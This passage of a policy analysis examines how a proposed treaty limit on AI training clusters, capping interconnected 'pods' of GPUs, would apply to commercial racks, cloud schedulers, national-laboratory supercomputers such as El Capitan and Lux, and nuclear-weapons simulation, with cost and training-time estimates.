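Applying a limit of 128 H100-equivalents to existing racks is awkward because their GPUs aren't wired in separable groups. In a GB200 rack, each GPU has 18 links, one to each of 18 switch chips, so every switch chip serves all 72 GPUs. Removing some of the switch chips slows communication between the GPUs but leaves all 72 connected.

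Operators could use software to divide the rack into two pods of 36 GPUs, as cloud companies do when they rent out parts of a rack. This would need no new hardware, but the owner could undo the division within minutes, so inspectors would have to monitor the settings continuously.

The physical alternative is to remove GPUs. A GB200 rack could keep 12 of its 18 trays, or 48 GPUs, so the GPUs from two full racks would fill three reduced ones. Feng and colleagues attribute $2.16 million of a rack's $3 million price to the GPUs and processors. The third rack's switches, cables and frame would therefore cost around $840,000, or 14% of the original $6 million, before labour, floor space and cooling. The GPUs from one Rubin rack would fill about two and a half racks of 28 GPUs each, and at the same prices the extra equipment would add over 40% to the cost of the original rack.

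Removing trays from installed GB200 racks would add very little breakout time, because a violator's slowest job is building the network between racks, and that takes the same work whether or not the racks are full. Putting the trays back would probably take hours per rack. The main benefit is that a single GB200 pod would need 96 days instead of 64 to perform 10²⁴ operations. An agreement could leave installed GB200 racks whole at little risk and apply the limit to new ones. Rubin racks are a harder case, because cutting them to 28 GPUs would raise a pod's time for the same number of operations from 18 days to 47.

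Google's machines would be much easier to divide. Their optical switches use movable mirrors to connect racks of 64 TPUs, and Google already repositions the mirrors between jobs. Two racks hold exactly 128 chips. Moving the mirrors again could reconnect the racks just as easily, so inspectors would have to unplug the fibres between pods or take custody of the switches.

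## Idle capacity in commercial clouds

A cloud company rents the same chips to many customers, so its income depends on finding jobs for free chips, which pods make harder. By the rough estimates below, a large cloud with a mix of customers would lose 1% to 17% of its capacity under the rack pod limit and 6% to 31% under the 128-chip pod limit. The ranges are wide mainly because some jobs can start in any pod with room, while others have to run where their data already is.

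### How free chips become unusable

When a customer asks for GPUs, a program called a scheduler looks for them. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman et al., 2019) describes how this works on Philly, a Microsoft service for training models. A training job needs all its GPUs at once, so the scheduler spends two or three minutes collecting them on as few servers as possible. If it can't find enough, it releases the ones it has and tries again two minutes later. After several failures, it accepts GPUs that are further apart.

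Free chips that no waiting job can use are a sign of fragmentation. *COMPASS-ABS* (Zhou and Wu, 2026) gives the example of three nodes with 3, 5 and 2 free GPUs. A job that needs two groups of four GPUs, each within one node, can't start even though ten GPUs are free, because only one node has room for a group.

Fragmentation affects large jobs most. In 96,260 Philly jobs from late 2017, it caused 59% of the queueing delays for jobs of 2 to 4 GPUs and 98% for jobs of more than 8. Customers exceeding their share of the cluster caused the rest. Large jobs started much sooner when the scheduler spread them over 16 servers instead of two or four, but a pod limit rules this out whenever the servers are in different pods. The limit could also improve utilization, since the GPUs in use on Philly were only about 52% busy, partly because the scheduler had scattered jobs. Jeon and colleagues recommend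 that schedulers wait longer for GPUs that are close together, which a pod limit would enforce.

Pods add a second boundary, around groups of nodes. Suppose a cloud has 100 pods of 16 eight-GPU nodes, and a quarter of the nodes are free, scattered at random. If the 400 free nodes were all connected at full speed, they could run 25 jobs of 128 GPUs. With pods, each of those jobs needs an entirely empty pod, and there would almost certainly be none. Only about three of the 100 pods would have room for even a 64-GPU job. A good scheduler would do better by filling some pods and keeping others empty.

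### Measurements at Alibaba

Two studies of the Chinese company Alibaba's clusters measure fragmentation without pods. Weng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Beware of Fragmentation*, followed a cluster of 1,280 GPUs for a week. Jobs held 77.6% of its capacity on average, and the current workload couldn't use 21% to 42% of the remainder, which is 5% to 9% of the whole cluster. Another cluster, with more than 6,200 GPUs, couldn't accept more jobs even though 500 GPUs were unallocated. In an emulation of a cluster that size, a scheduler designed to limit fragmentation allocated up to 290 more GPUs.

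Much of that waste came from jobs that shared a GPU, and such sharing has since become rare at Alibaba. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed six months of records from 2025, with 14 million jobs on 155,410 GPUs. The median request was 2 GPUs, the mean was 11, and the largest job used over 2,000. The records exclude the training of Alibaba's largest models, which runs on separate clusters.

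In one test, Li and colleagues counted how many large jobs could start on the cluster's free GPUs, with and without a rule that each job must stay under one network switch. Each switch connects 256 to 512 GPUs, so the rule resembles a pod limit.

| GPU type | 128-GPU jobs, no rule | 128-GPU jobs, one switch | 256-GPU jobs, no rule | 256-GPU jobs, one switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
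| Nvidia L20 | 14 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Nvidia H20 | 32 | 17 | 15 | 4 |
| XPU-A (another vendor's chip) | 87 | 77 | 42 | 31 |
| Any mix of types | 144 | 94 | 70 | 35 |

The rule made 6,400 GPUs, or 4% of the cluster, unusable for the 128-GPU jobs. The popular Nvidia chips were affected most because few were free in any one place. A 128-GPU pod would be more restrictive than these switches, since a 128-GPU job would need every GPU in it. But jobs at Alibaba can still run across switches, so the company has less reason to keep whole groups free than it would under a limit.

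Small jobs would fit into pods fairly easily. Zhou and Wu report that in two training traces, 38% and 64% of the pieces that had to stay within one node needed a single GPU, and nearly all the others needed 2, 4 or 8. These sizes divide evenly into a pod of 128 GPUs. In a rack of 72, a 64-GPU job leaves eight GPUs free, which one eight-GPU job can fill.

### Spare capacity for peaks

Demand also varies by chance, so a cloud provider that wants to start urgent jobs immediately needs more chips than it uses on average. If jobs start independently, the number running at any moment varies by about the square root of its average. A reserve of three times that square root falls short about one time in 700.

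Suppose customers use 10,000 GPUs on average, with one GPU per job. The number in use varies by about 100, so a single large pool needs 300 spare GPUs to cover three times that variation. If the same demand is split among 100 separate pools, each runs 100 jobs on average, varies by 10 and needs 30 spares, for a total of 3,000. In general, N separate pools need √N times the total reserve of one large pool, because a busy pool can't use another pool's idle GPUs.

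Larger jobs make demand less even, because each one takes several GPUs at once. The same rule gives these approximate reserves, as a share of the chips in each pool:

| | One pool of 12,800 chips | Separate pods of 128 | Separate racks of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-GPU jobs | 3% | 23% | 30% |
| Eight-GPU jobs | 7% | 52% | 62% |

The table assumes that each job can run in only one particular pod, so most clouds would lose less than it shows. If a scheduler can send a new job to any pod with room, the pods work almost like one pool for small jobs, however slow the links between them. The square-root rule applies in full only if something ties the job to one pod, such as a large dataset or a model that takes days to load.

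The rule also doesn't apply when demand peaks everywhere at once. Alibaba's customers ask for many more GPUs by day than at night, and a single pool needs as many extra chips to meet the daytime peak as separate pods do. Batch jobs that can wait in a queue need no reserve.

### Failed chips in sealed pods

An ordinary cloud can replace a failed chip from a shared stock or move the job to another node. Google's machines can also route around a failure using optical switches, which *TPU v4* (2023) compares to a plugboard that skips failed units. *InfiniteHBD* (2025) prices the 48 switches in a 4,096-chip machine at $80,000 each, or about $940 per chip.

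A sealed pod that accepts only its original chips, like the fixed set described earlier, needs its own spares. If 5% of chips failed each year and inspectors allowed replacements every three months, a pod of 128 would lose an average of 1.6 chips per quarter but would need five spares to be 99% sure of having enough. One hundred such pods would need 500 spares, compared with about 190 if they could draw on a shared store. A rack of 72 would need four spares, equal to nearly 6% of its chips.

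A node with one dead chip can't run an eight-GPU job, though its other seven chips can still do smaller work. By the end of the quarter, one or two of the pod's 16 nodes would typically be in this state. If nobody could open the pod for four years, its capacity over that time would average about 9% below full. A throttled cable with an inspector beside it avoids most of this loss, because the inspector can let a technician swap dead chips.

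### Moving jobs and their data

Cloud providers reduce fragmentation by moving running jobs onto fewer nodes. In a replay of two months of records, Alibaba's method cut the number of partly filled nodes by 20.2%. The method starts a new copy of a job before stopping the old one, so customers notice no interruption. About 40% of tasks are too important to move.

Pods would make these moves easier to plan. Li and colleagues found that a computer needed about five minutes to compute the best plan for 25 nodes but two days for 100, so it could solve a 16-node pod exactly. But each pod would still have some idle capacity, even if it were packed perfectly. Zhou and Wu prove that, for a suitable mix of jobs, their scheduler never leaves more than two avoidable partly filled nodes, however large the cluster. Applied to each pod separately, the guarantee would allow two such nodes in every 16-node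 pod.

Closing those gaps requires moving jobs between pods, which the slow link delays. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Sending it takes 8 minutes at 1 Gb/s and more than five days at 1 Mb/s. A training job has much more to move because it also needs the optimiser's running averages for every parameter.

Slow links would also hinder the sale of idle capacity. Alibaba's guaranteed jobs occupy 68% of its GPUs. Cheaper spot jobs, which the cloud may stop at short notice, raise the total to 93%. Spot jobs run partly on chips that other customers have reserved for peaks and lend out at night. When one of those customers wants a chip back, the spot job has at most 60 seconds to finish. In that time it could send 7.5 GB to another pod at 1 Gb/s, or 7.5 MB at 1 Mb/s. Most spot jobs would have to save their progress inside the pod and wait there for another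 free chip, even if other pods had many free chips.

### What the lost capacity is worth

The estimates at the start of this section come from three sources of loss:

| | Rack pod limit | 128-chip pod limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps too small for the next job | 1–8% | 1–4% |
| Extra spares | 0–4% | 0–2% |
| Spot jobs that can't use free chips | 0–5% | 5–25% |
| Total | 1–17% | 6–31% |

The first row is based on a gap of about half a job in each pod, using Alibaba's median job for the low figure and its mean for the high one. The second row is zero if technicians can replace chips from outside. The third row is based on spot jobs, which use 25% of capacity at Alibaba. The assumed loss is up to a fifth of these jobs under the rack pod limit. Under the 128-chip pod limit, it is a fifth if the pod gets occasional fast connections for loading models, and all of them in the worst case. These fractions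 are guesses, because nobody has measured them. The high totals are probably too high, because spot jobs could fill some of the gaps and run on spare chips until a failure.

A cost per chip-hour converts these shares into money. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that xAI's Colossus cost $7 billion for 200,000 chips, mostly H100s, and drew 300 MW. Spreading the hardware cost over four years, as in the earlier GB200 estimate, gives $1.00 per chip-hour, and electricity adds 12 cents. SemiAnalysis gives a similar figure for an H100, $1.17, and its May 2026 figure for a GB200 was $2.21.

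At those prices, 100,000 GB200s cost about $1.9 billion a year, and the rack pod limit would waste $20 million to $330 million of that. For 100,000 H100s, which cost about $1 billion a year, the 128-chip pod limit would waste $60 million to $320 million. A cloud that turns customers away loses the rental price, which is normally higher than its own cost. But the largest item in the table would be the least expensive capacity to lose, because spot jobs pay less than the normal price.

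For a new cloud, the saving on the scale-out network offsets part of the loss. Feng and colleagues estimate this saving at $660,000 per rack, which is about 26 cents per chip-hour over four years, or 12% of the GB200's price. A new cloud built as separate racks might break even, although it would still need some network for storage and customer traffic.

### Inference fleets

One reply is that most cloud chips run inference, and inference fleets already consist of many independent copies of a model. Online inference makes up 55% of Alibaba's workload. Most of the models are also small. In one month of records for Alibaba's Qwen models, those with up to 30 billion parameters used 61% of the GPU hours, and those above 100 billion used only 4%.

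The reply is right for a popular model that runs in many pods. Requests are tiny, so a router can send each one to any pod with free capacity, and the pods effectively share one reserve. These fleets also have a lot of slack. In Alibaba's online inference, the median utilization of the GPUs' computing units was only 6%, though many of those GPUs were short of memory or held in reserve for peaks and failures.

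It is much weaker for a cloud that serves hundreds of different models, each on a few GPUs. At 1 Mb/s, weights load too slowly for the cloud to switch pods between models as demand shifts. The cloud would have to keep spare copies of every model running, and the square-root rule would apply to each model separately. Slow loading would also be a problem for customers who run large batches at spot prices, because their jobs depend on moving to wherever chips are free.

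Companies that fine-tune mid-sized models, training them further on their own data, would lose more. A common setup needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 1.1 TB and fits on about four eight-GPU nodes. Either pod has room for that. But the original weights alone take 19 minutes to arrive at 1 Gb/s and 13 days at 1 Mb/s, and the finished model takes as long to send out. If the cloud interrupts the job, the job can resume quickly only in the pod that holds its terabyte of saved progress. Fine-tuning all of DeepSeek R1 this way would need 10.7 TB of memory, slightly more than a pod of 128 H100s has. Many customers could avoid these problems by training only a small set of added weights, which takes far less memory and produces a much smaller file.

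A few customers need more chips than any pod has. The largest generative AI job in Alibaba's records used over 2,000 GPUs and more than 800,000 GPU-hours, or about 17 days on that many GPUs. It would take nearly nine months on 128 of the same GPUs and 15 months on 72. If the GPUs were H800s, which compute as fast as H100s, and ran at 40% of their peak, the job performed about 10²⁴ operations, the threshold at which the MIRI draft prohibits training. A regulator might therefore consider slowing such a job a benefit of the limits.

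## National-laboratory supercomputers as possible training clusters

A halt on AI training would need to account for scientific supercomputers. Several of them could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations within about four days, and El Capitan, the largest in the US, could do it in about 18 hours. The biggest commercial clusters are more than twenty times larger, but a halt would put those under inspection. Any supercomputer left out of the inspections would then be one of the most powerful uninspected training clusters.

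### What the draft agreement asks of them

Scher and colleagues give "every supercomputer" as an example of a cluster that governments must declare, which is only a slight exaggeration. KAIROS, in Toulouse, ranked only 446th in the world in June 2026, but it has 64 Nvidia GH200s, each roughly an H100 joined to an ordinary processor. That is four times the registration threshold, though KAIROS would fit inside either reference pod.

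The register would list each machine's chips, their serial numbers and the links between them, and governments would update it every 90 days. Retired chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so a laboratory couldn't simply sell its old machine when a new one arrived.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) asks whether developers could repurpose hardware that wasn't built for AI, such as gaming GPUs and ordinary processors. Most large scientific machines already use AI accelerators, but the question does apply to Japan's Fugaku and China's LineShine, which have only ordinary processors. The draft agreement would probably cover both machines, since its notes extend monitoring to any cluster above the threshold that could train AI. A climate centre that went back to ordinary processors might escape a pod limit written for GPUs, but it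 would still have to declare its machine.

### The largest machines in use

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic. An exascale machine reaches 10¹⁸ operations per second on that test. AI training uses 16 bits or fewer, so the ranking is a poor guide to AI capacity. The chip counts below are calculated from core counts in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). El Capitan, for example, has 11,340,000 cores at 252 per chip, which gives 45,000 chips. The H100-equivalents are based on each chip's advertised 16-bit speed, except for LineShine.

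| Machine | Chips | H100-equivalents | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, US | 45,000 AMD MI300A | 44,600 | Slingshot-11 |
| Aurora, US | 63,700 Intel Max GPUs | 32,000–54,000 | Slingshot-11 |
| JUPITER, Germany | 23,500 Nvidia GH200 | 23,500 | InfiniBand |
| Frontier, US | 38,400 AMD MI250X | 14,900 | Slingshot-11 |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,400 Nvidia GH200 | 10,400 | Slingshot-11 |
| LineShine, China | 45,360 LX2 processors | at least 8,000 | LingQi |
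| Fugaku, Japan | 159,000 A64FX processors | 2,200 | Tofu D |

All seven are in use. Slingshot-11 and JUPITER's InfiniBand links run at 200 Gb/s, half the speed of a typical port in an AI cluster.

Aurora's H100-equivalent count is uncertain because its chips seem to run below their advertised speed. The list's 64-bit peak works out to 31 TFLOP/s per GPU, while Intel advertises 52. If 16-bit speed falls in the same proportion, the count is about 32,000. Pilz and colleagues call El Capitan the largest known public AI supercomputer, which also supports the lower count for Aurora.

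LineShine took first place in June 2026. Its figure of 7.92 exaflops comes from a mixed-precision benchmark, so its peak must be higher. That result was only 3.6 times its 64-bit result, compared with 9.6 times for El Capitan. TOP500 (2026) considers LineShine's smaller gain consistent with a machine that has no accelerators.

Much less is known about China's other machines. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that China had several exascale-class systems but no longer submitted them to the list. Pilz and colleagues' data include one large Chinese machine, Sunway OceanLight, with more than 100,000 chips, but they had few details and weren't sure whether to count its processors as AI chips. A declaration rule could reveal a lot about these Chinese machines, though it would add little to what is already public about the American and European ones.

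### Machines announced since 2025

The US Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, has ordered or announced several systems that are designed for AI from the start.

Lux, at Oak Ridge, opened to scientists in November 2026. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) reports that it has more than 4,000 GPUs, each with a 400 Gb/s port, and a peak of 20 exaflops at 8 bits. The 16-bit peak would be half that, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Lux is therefore about as large as Alps for AI, although it is only half as fast on the 64-bit test.

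Argonne National Laboratory plans much larger systems. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* describes two, Solstice and Equinox, with a combined 2,200 exaflops. That is 20 PFLOP/s per GPU, which matches Nvidia's rating for 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity. At 16 bits without sparsity, the combined total would be an eighth as large.

| System | Laboratory | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status |
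|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | over 4,000 AMD MI355X | about 10,000 | in use |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD GPUs | – | delivery due in 2028 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | about 25,000 | announced for early 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | about 250,000 | announced October 2025 |
| Janus and Tara | Argonne | Nvidia | – | announced March 2026 |
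| Mission | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | – | due in 2027 |
| Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | – | due in 2028 |

The Los Alamos dates come from Bennet (2026), *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*. The entry for Janus and Tara comes from their builder, HPE.

Solstice may not be built as first announced. In July 2026 Argonne asked companies how they might help build a centre with 100,000 GPUs (Smith 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). The first phase would need at least $6 billion of private money. The centre would have the same size, site and GPU supplier as Solstice, so adding the two together might count one machine twice.

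### How long a training run would take

The time for a training run is roughly:

time = operations ÷ (chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the training program achieves. Each of El Capitan's 45,000 chips has a peak speed of 980 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. At 35% utilisation, the machine performs 1.54 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so 10²⁴ operations take 18 hours and 10²⁶ take 75 days. Some sources list about 44,500 chips, which would add a day to the longer run. The next table applies the same utilisation to the other machines.

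| Machine | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 18 hours | 75 days |
| Aurora | 15 to 25 hours | 62 to 104 days |
| JUPITER | 34 hours | 142 days |
| Frontier | 54 hours | 7 months |
| Alps or Lux | about 3 days | 11 months |
| LineShine | at most 4 days | at most 14 months |
| Fugaku | 15 days | 4 years |
| Solstice, if built | 3 hours | 13 days |

Multiplying El Capitan's chip count by the rated speed per chip gives a peak of 4.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. This matches an independent estimate by Pilz and colleagues, who put the machine at 22% of xAI's Colossus. Colossus reached 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations per second in early 2025.

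The utilisation is less certain. On the mixed-precision benchmark, which consists mostly of the large matrix multiplications that suit these chips best, El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflops, or about 39% of its peak. Training also involves work that suits the chips less well, so 35% looks optimistic. At 20%, El Capitan would need 32 hours for 10²⁴ operations, which still fits into a weekend, and 131 days for 10²⁶, which would be a serious commitment of the machine.

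If a pod limit divided El Capitan into 128-chip pods, one pod working alone would need about nine months for 10²⁴ operations at 35% utilisation. If the agreement exempted the machine, the breakout time would be about 18 hours. (The earlier figure of 91 days for a pod of H100s assumed 8-bit arithmetic and higher utilisation.)

### Next to commercial clusters

One objection is that scientific machines are now too small to matter. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites figures from the research company Epoch AI that put the two largest commercial sites at a combined 2.12 million H100-equivalents. A site with half that capacity, the average of the two, would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 45 minutes and 10²⁶ in just over three days. El Capitan has about 4% of such a site's capacity. The comparison is rough because Epoch may convert chips at a lower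 precision than 16 bits.

Public machines are also falling further behind private ones. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the public share of AI supercomputing capacity fell from about 60% in 2019 to 15% in 2025. The November 2026 TOP500 had 27 new systems, the fewest since the list began, and no change in the top ten, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

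The agreement's threshold is a fixed number of operations, which does not rise as commercial clusters grow. This weakens the objection, which would be a good one if the agreement restricted only the very largest training runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which El Capitan could perform in three days. Solstice would also close much of the gap with commercial clusters. According to NVIDIA and Oracle, OpenAI trained and served GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on a cluster of more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. Argonne plans about the same number for Solstice.

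### Models already trained on scientific machines

Public supercomputers have already been used to train models that the draft would prohibit. The clearest case is Apertus, an open language model that Swiss researchers trained on Alps and released in 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, six times the limit. The Apertus technical report describes runs on up to 4,096 GPUs, about two-fifths of the machine, at around 720 tokens per second per GPU. These figures imply 31% utilisation and a run of about two months.

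An earlier study on Frontier, *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023), tested much larger models without training them to completion. Training ran at 38% of peak speed with a 22-billion-parameter model and at 32% with a trillion-parameter model, which used 3,072 of the machine's GPUs. The paper is old for this field, but it showed that AMD chips on a Slingshot network could handle a model of that size.

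Argonne uses Aurora for AuroraGPT, a family of language models for science that began at around 7 billion parameters. The laboratory's weather model gives a better idea of what the machine can do. *AERIS* (Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues, 2025) reports a sustained 10.2 exaflops in mixed precision on 10,080 nodes, nearly all of Aurora. At that speed, 10²⁴ operations would take 27 hours. This is only about 20% of Intel's advertised peak, but about a third of the lower estimate of Aurora's speed.

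In 2024 Japanese researchers released Fugaku-LLM, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on Fugaku, which uses ordinary processors. They trained it on 380 billion tokens using 13,824 of the machine's 159,000 nodes. That took about 3 × 10²² operations, well below the prohibited level but three times the level at which the draft requires monitoring. This at least partly answers Barnett and Scher's question, because it shows that hardware without AI accelerators can train a modest language model, though doing so takes a national supercomputer.

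### What slows training down

Most AI software is written for Nvidia GPUs first. Developers had to adapt it to AMD chips for Frontier, Intel chips for Aurora and Fujitsu processors for Fugaku, and some features still arrive late or run slowly. JUPITER and Alps use Nvidia chips, so they avoid most of these problems.

Older chips are a more lasting handicap. Frontier's GPUs can't use 8-bit floating-point arithmetic to speed up training, while those in El Capitan, JUPITER, Alps and Lux can.

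Storage can also delay a training run, because training data and checkpoints often pass through a file system that all users share. This seems to be less of a problem on new machines. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes 16 TB at 16 bytes per parameter. Each Lux node has more than 24 TB of its own fast storage, and the machine can also use a shared file system of more than 600 PB.

In normal times, the queue for computing time is probably the largest obstacle. Computing centres divide a machine among many projects and limit how long each job can run, so a team that needs half the machine for two months must persuade the others to wait. A government that had decided to break an agreement could order the queue cleared. It could also pay engineers to adapt the software in advance, and their work would closely resemble what the laboratories already do. Of these obstacles, only the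 age of the chips would slow a determined state for long.

### The Genesis Mission

An executive order in November 2025 created the Genesis Mission, a US programme to speed up research with AI. The order calls for scientific foundation models (large models that users can adapt to many tasks) trained on federal data. It also calls for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). The first year's cohort has 297 projects. Those on Lux include an agent system for designing fusion power plants, a "factory" for AI models of new materials, and forecasts of river flow in the Tennessee Valley.

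Lux runs these projects alongside ordinary simulations, which makes an exemption for scientific computing hard to define. An exemption for the machine would cover everything on it, including AI training. An exemption for its owner wouldn't work much better, because a company controls about half of the machine's time. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) reports that about half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission and the rest to AMD. At 35% utilisation, either half would be enough for more than forty training runs a year of 10²⁴ operations each.

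That leaves exemptions for particular jobs, which would require monitoring. A river forecast might use a conventional simulation, a trained model or both, on the same GPUs and through the same scheduler. An agent could run a simulation, train a small model on the results and use that model to choose the next simulation, all within one job. Keeping AI chips apart from unrelated computers, as the draft prefers, wouldn't help, because El Capitan's chips combine ordinary processor cores and a GPU in one package.

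The draft defines a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters, so its training rules cover scientific models, such as those that predict rainfall, as well as language models. For a run above 10²² operations, a laboratory would have to hand over its code, give supervised access to its data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Fifty of Lux's roughly 500 nodes would reach that threshold in eight hours. If the 297 Genesis projects shared their half of Lux equally, each could perform about 15 times the threshold number of operations a year.

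The coalition's technical body could grant exceptions, even above 10²⁴ operations, for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that its director-general considers safe. Many Genesis projects might qualify, since models of rivers or alloys seem unlikely to lead to superintelligence. But the agents that automate research are much closer to what the draft is meant to stop.

The inspectors would be a problem at some laboratories. El Capitan mainly simulates nuclear weapons, and the draft would require a Chinese inspector on site whenever the machine's owners wanted to train a model using more than 10²² operations. The whole machine could perform that many operations in 11 minutes.

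## Nuclear stockpile computing

The United States carried out its last nuclear explosive test in September 1992. Since then its weapons laboratories have used simulations, old test data and non-nuclear experiments to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. A pod limit would severely slow the largest of these simulations. A government that refused the limit would probably refuse inspectors too, and a machine like El Capitan could then train a large AI model outside the agreement.

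### Why the laboratories rely on simulation

Over decades, the plutonium in a warhead decays, and its explosives and plastics break down. Engineers replace old parts, sometimes with new materials because factories no longer make the originals. Aging and replacement both make a warhead less like the ones the laboratories tested. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Advanced Simulation and Computing FY25 Implementation Plan* (2024), every weapon in the stockpile is at some stage of life extension, which replaces parts so that the warhead can stay in service.

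Physicists can tune a simulation to match old tests, but the tuning becomes less reliable as warheads change. The laboratories therefore compare M, the margin by which a component's expected performance exceeds the minimum it needs, with U, the uncertainty in that estimate. If a component needs to deliver 100 units of energy and the simulation predicts 130, give or take 20, then M is 30, U is 20 and M/U is 1.5. A ratio near or below 1 means the component might fail. Increasing M requires changing the weapon, but a bigger computer can raise the ratio by reducing U.

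These results contribute to an annual assessment of the stockpile, which goes to the president and Congress.

### Why the codes are tightly coupled

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains US nuclear warheads, pays for the codes and computers through its Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC) programme. ASC's main codes are multiphysics codes, which simulate several physical processes together.

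At the pressures inside an exploding weapon, metal flows like a fluid. The hydrodynamics part of the code calculates this flow and needs a halo exchange between neighbouring regions. The radiation transport part calculates how X-rays carry energy through the material. Radiation heats the material and makes it expand, and the expanded material absorbs radiation differently, so the two parts have to exchange results at every time step.

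Radiation also travels much further than material in a time step. In a nanosecond, metal moving at 100 km/s covers a tenth of a millimetre, while X-rays can cover 30 centimetres if nothing absorbs them. In that time, the X-rays may cross parts of the simulation handled by many chips.

A common method of simulating radiation follows a random sample of radiation packets. The packets tend to crowd into a few regions, so some chips have too much work while others wait. NNSA's *Quarterly Highlights* (2025) reports that this method often takes the most computing time in large fusion and high-energy simulations. Los Alamos National Laboratory made some of these simulations up to four times as fast by dividing the radiation work among the chips separately from the other work and revising the division as the packets moved. Each revision sends cell data and packets to different chips, which could be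 very slow between pods.

### Run sizes and the effect of a limit

El Capitan began classified work at the end of March 2025. By August, Livermore had used it for sets of medium-resolution 3D simulations and several highly detailed ones for the annual assessment. NNSA doesn't give the number of chips, the run times or the amount of communication.

Livermore Vine's *The fastest in the world* (2025) puts El Capitan's peak speed at more than 22 times that of Sierra, the laboratory's previous flagship. The gain for weapons codes may be smaller. On HPCG, a benchmark limited mainly by memory speed, El Capitan reached 17.4 petaflops, about ten times Sierra's 1.8.

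The largest hydrodynamics run in Draeger (2025), a Livermore presentation, used 98 billion cells to simulate an instability like those in fusion experiments. For a rough estimate of the traffic, suppose the run filled El Capitan, the machine was divided into about 350 pods of 128 chips, and each cell stored ten 8-byte variables. Each pod would hold 280 million cells, with about 2.6 million on the surface of its block.

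| Data each pod sends | Size | No limit | 1 Gb/s | 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One halo exchange | 0.2 GB | 0.06 ms | 1.6 s | 27 min |
| The pod's whole block, if the code divides the work afresh | 22 GB | 7 ms | 3 min | 50 hours |

If a step normally took one second, one halo exchange per step would make the run 1.6 to 2.6 times as long at 1 Gb/s and about 1,600 times as long at 1 Mb/s. A weapons code would probably slow down more, since it has more variables and also has to move radiation. Running the code on a single pod would take about 350 times as long, so a one-day run would take almost a year, provided it fitted in memory.

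Smaller runs would lose much less. Medium-resolution simulations can run side by side if each fits in a pod. The laboratories also use 2D simulations, which treat the weapon as symmetrical around an axis. At the same resolution, a 2D version of the 98-billion-cell run would have 21 million cells and fit on one chip. But a 2D simulation represents a small dent in the metal as a groove all the way around the axis, so it is poorly suited to studying local damage or manufacturing flaws.

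Statistical methods can replace some of the detailed runs. NNSA reports that Sandia National Laboratories' Dakota software combines results from models of different accuracy, and that recent studies improved uncertainty calculations by up to a factor of 100.

### What the programme costs

The fiscal 2025 request for ASC was $879.5 million, less than 5% of what Congress provided for nuclear weapons activities that year. *Weapons Activities*, the Department of Energy's budget request for fiscal 2027, would give ASC $43.8 million more than in 2026, mainly to continue AI pilot projects. A separate law provides a further $115 million for AI.

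Livermore's ASC funding fell from $297 million in 2025 to $238 million in 2026, with $233 million requested for 2027, according to the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Tables* (2026). Most of the 2026 drop probably reflects the end of payments for El Capitan, the last of which was $51 million in 2025, rather than reduced support for simulation.

El Capitan cost $620 million, or $124 million a year over five years. If a limit made the machine useless, its owner would lose at most that much hardware value each year, though the government would probably value the lost simulations much more highly. The Department of Energy has budgeted $250 million each for Mission at Los Alamos and for El Capitan's successor at Livermore.

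### Other nuclear-armed states

The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990, Britain in 1991, and France and China in 1996. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment works closely with the American laboratories under a 1958 agreement. France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, replaced testing with a programme called Simulation, which combines supercomputers, X-ray images of non-nuclear explosions and a large laser. The CEA's EXA1 HE computer has about 2,700 Nvidia GH200s, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days at 35% utilisation.

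Russia designs its nuclear weapons at Sarov and Snezhinsk, and China at the China Academy of Engineering Physics. The TOP500 list omits some of China's largest systems, so it is a poor guide to which computers the academy uses. If the academy's codes run on Chinese processors without GPUs, a limit written for GPUs would slow American and French weapons work more than China's, and the US government would surely object.

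### Whether the stockpile needs more computing

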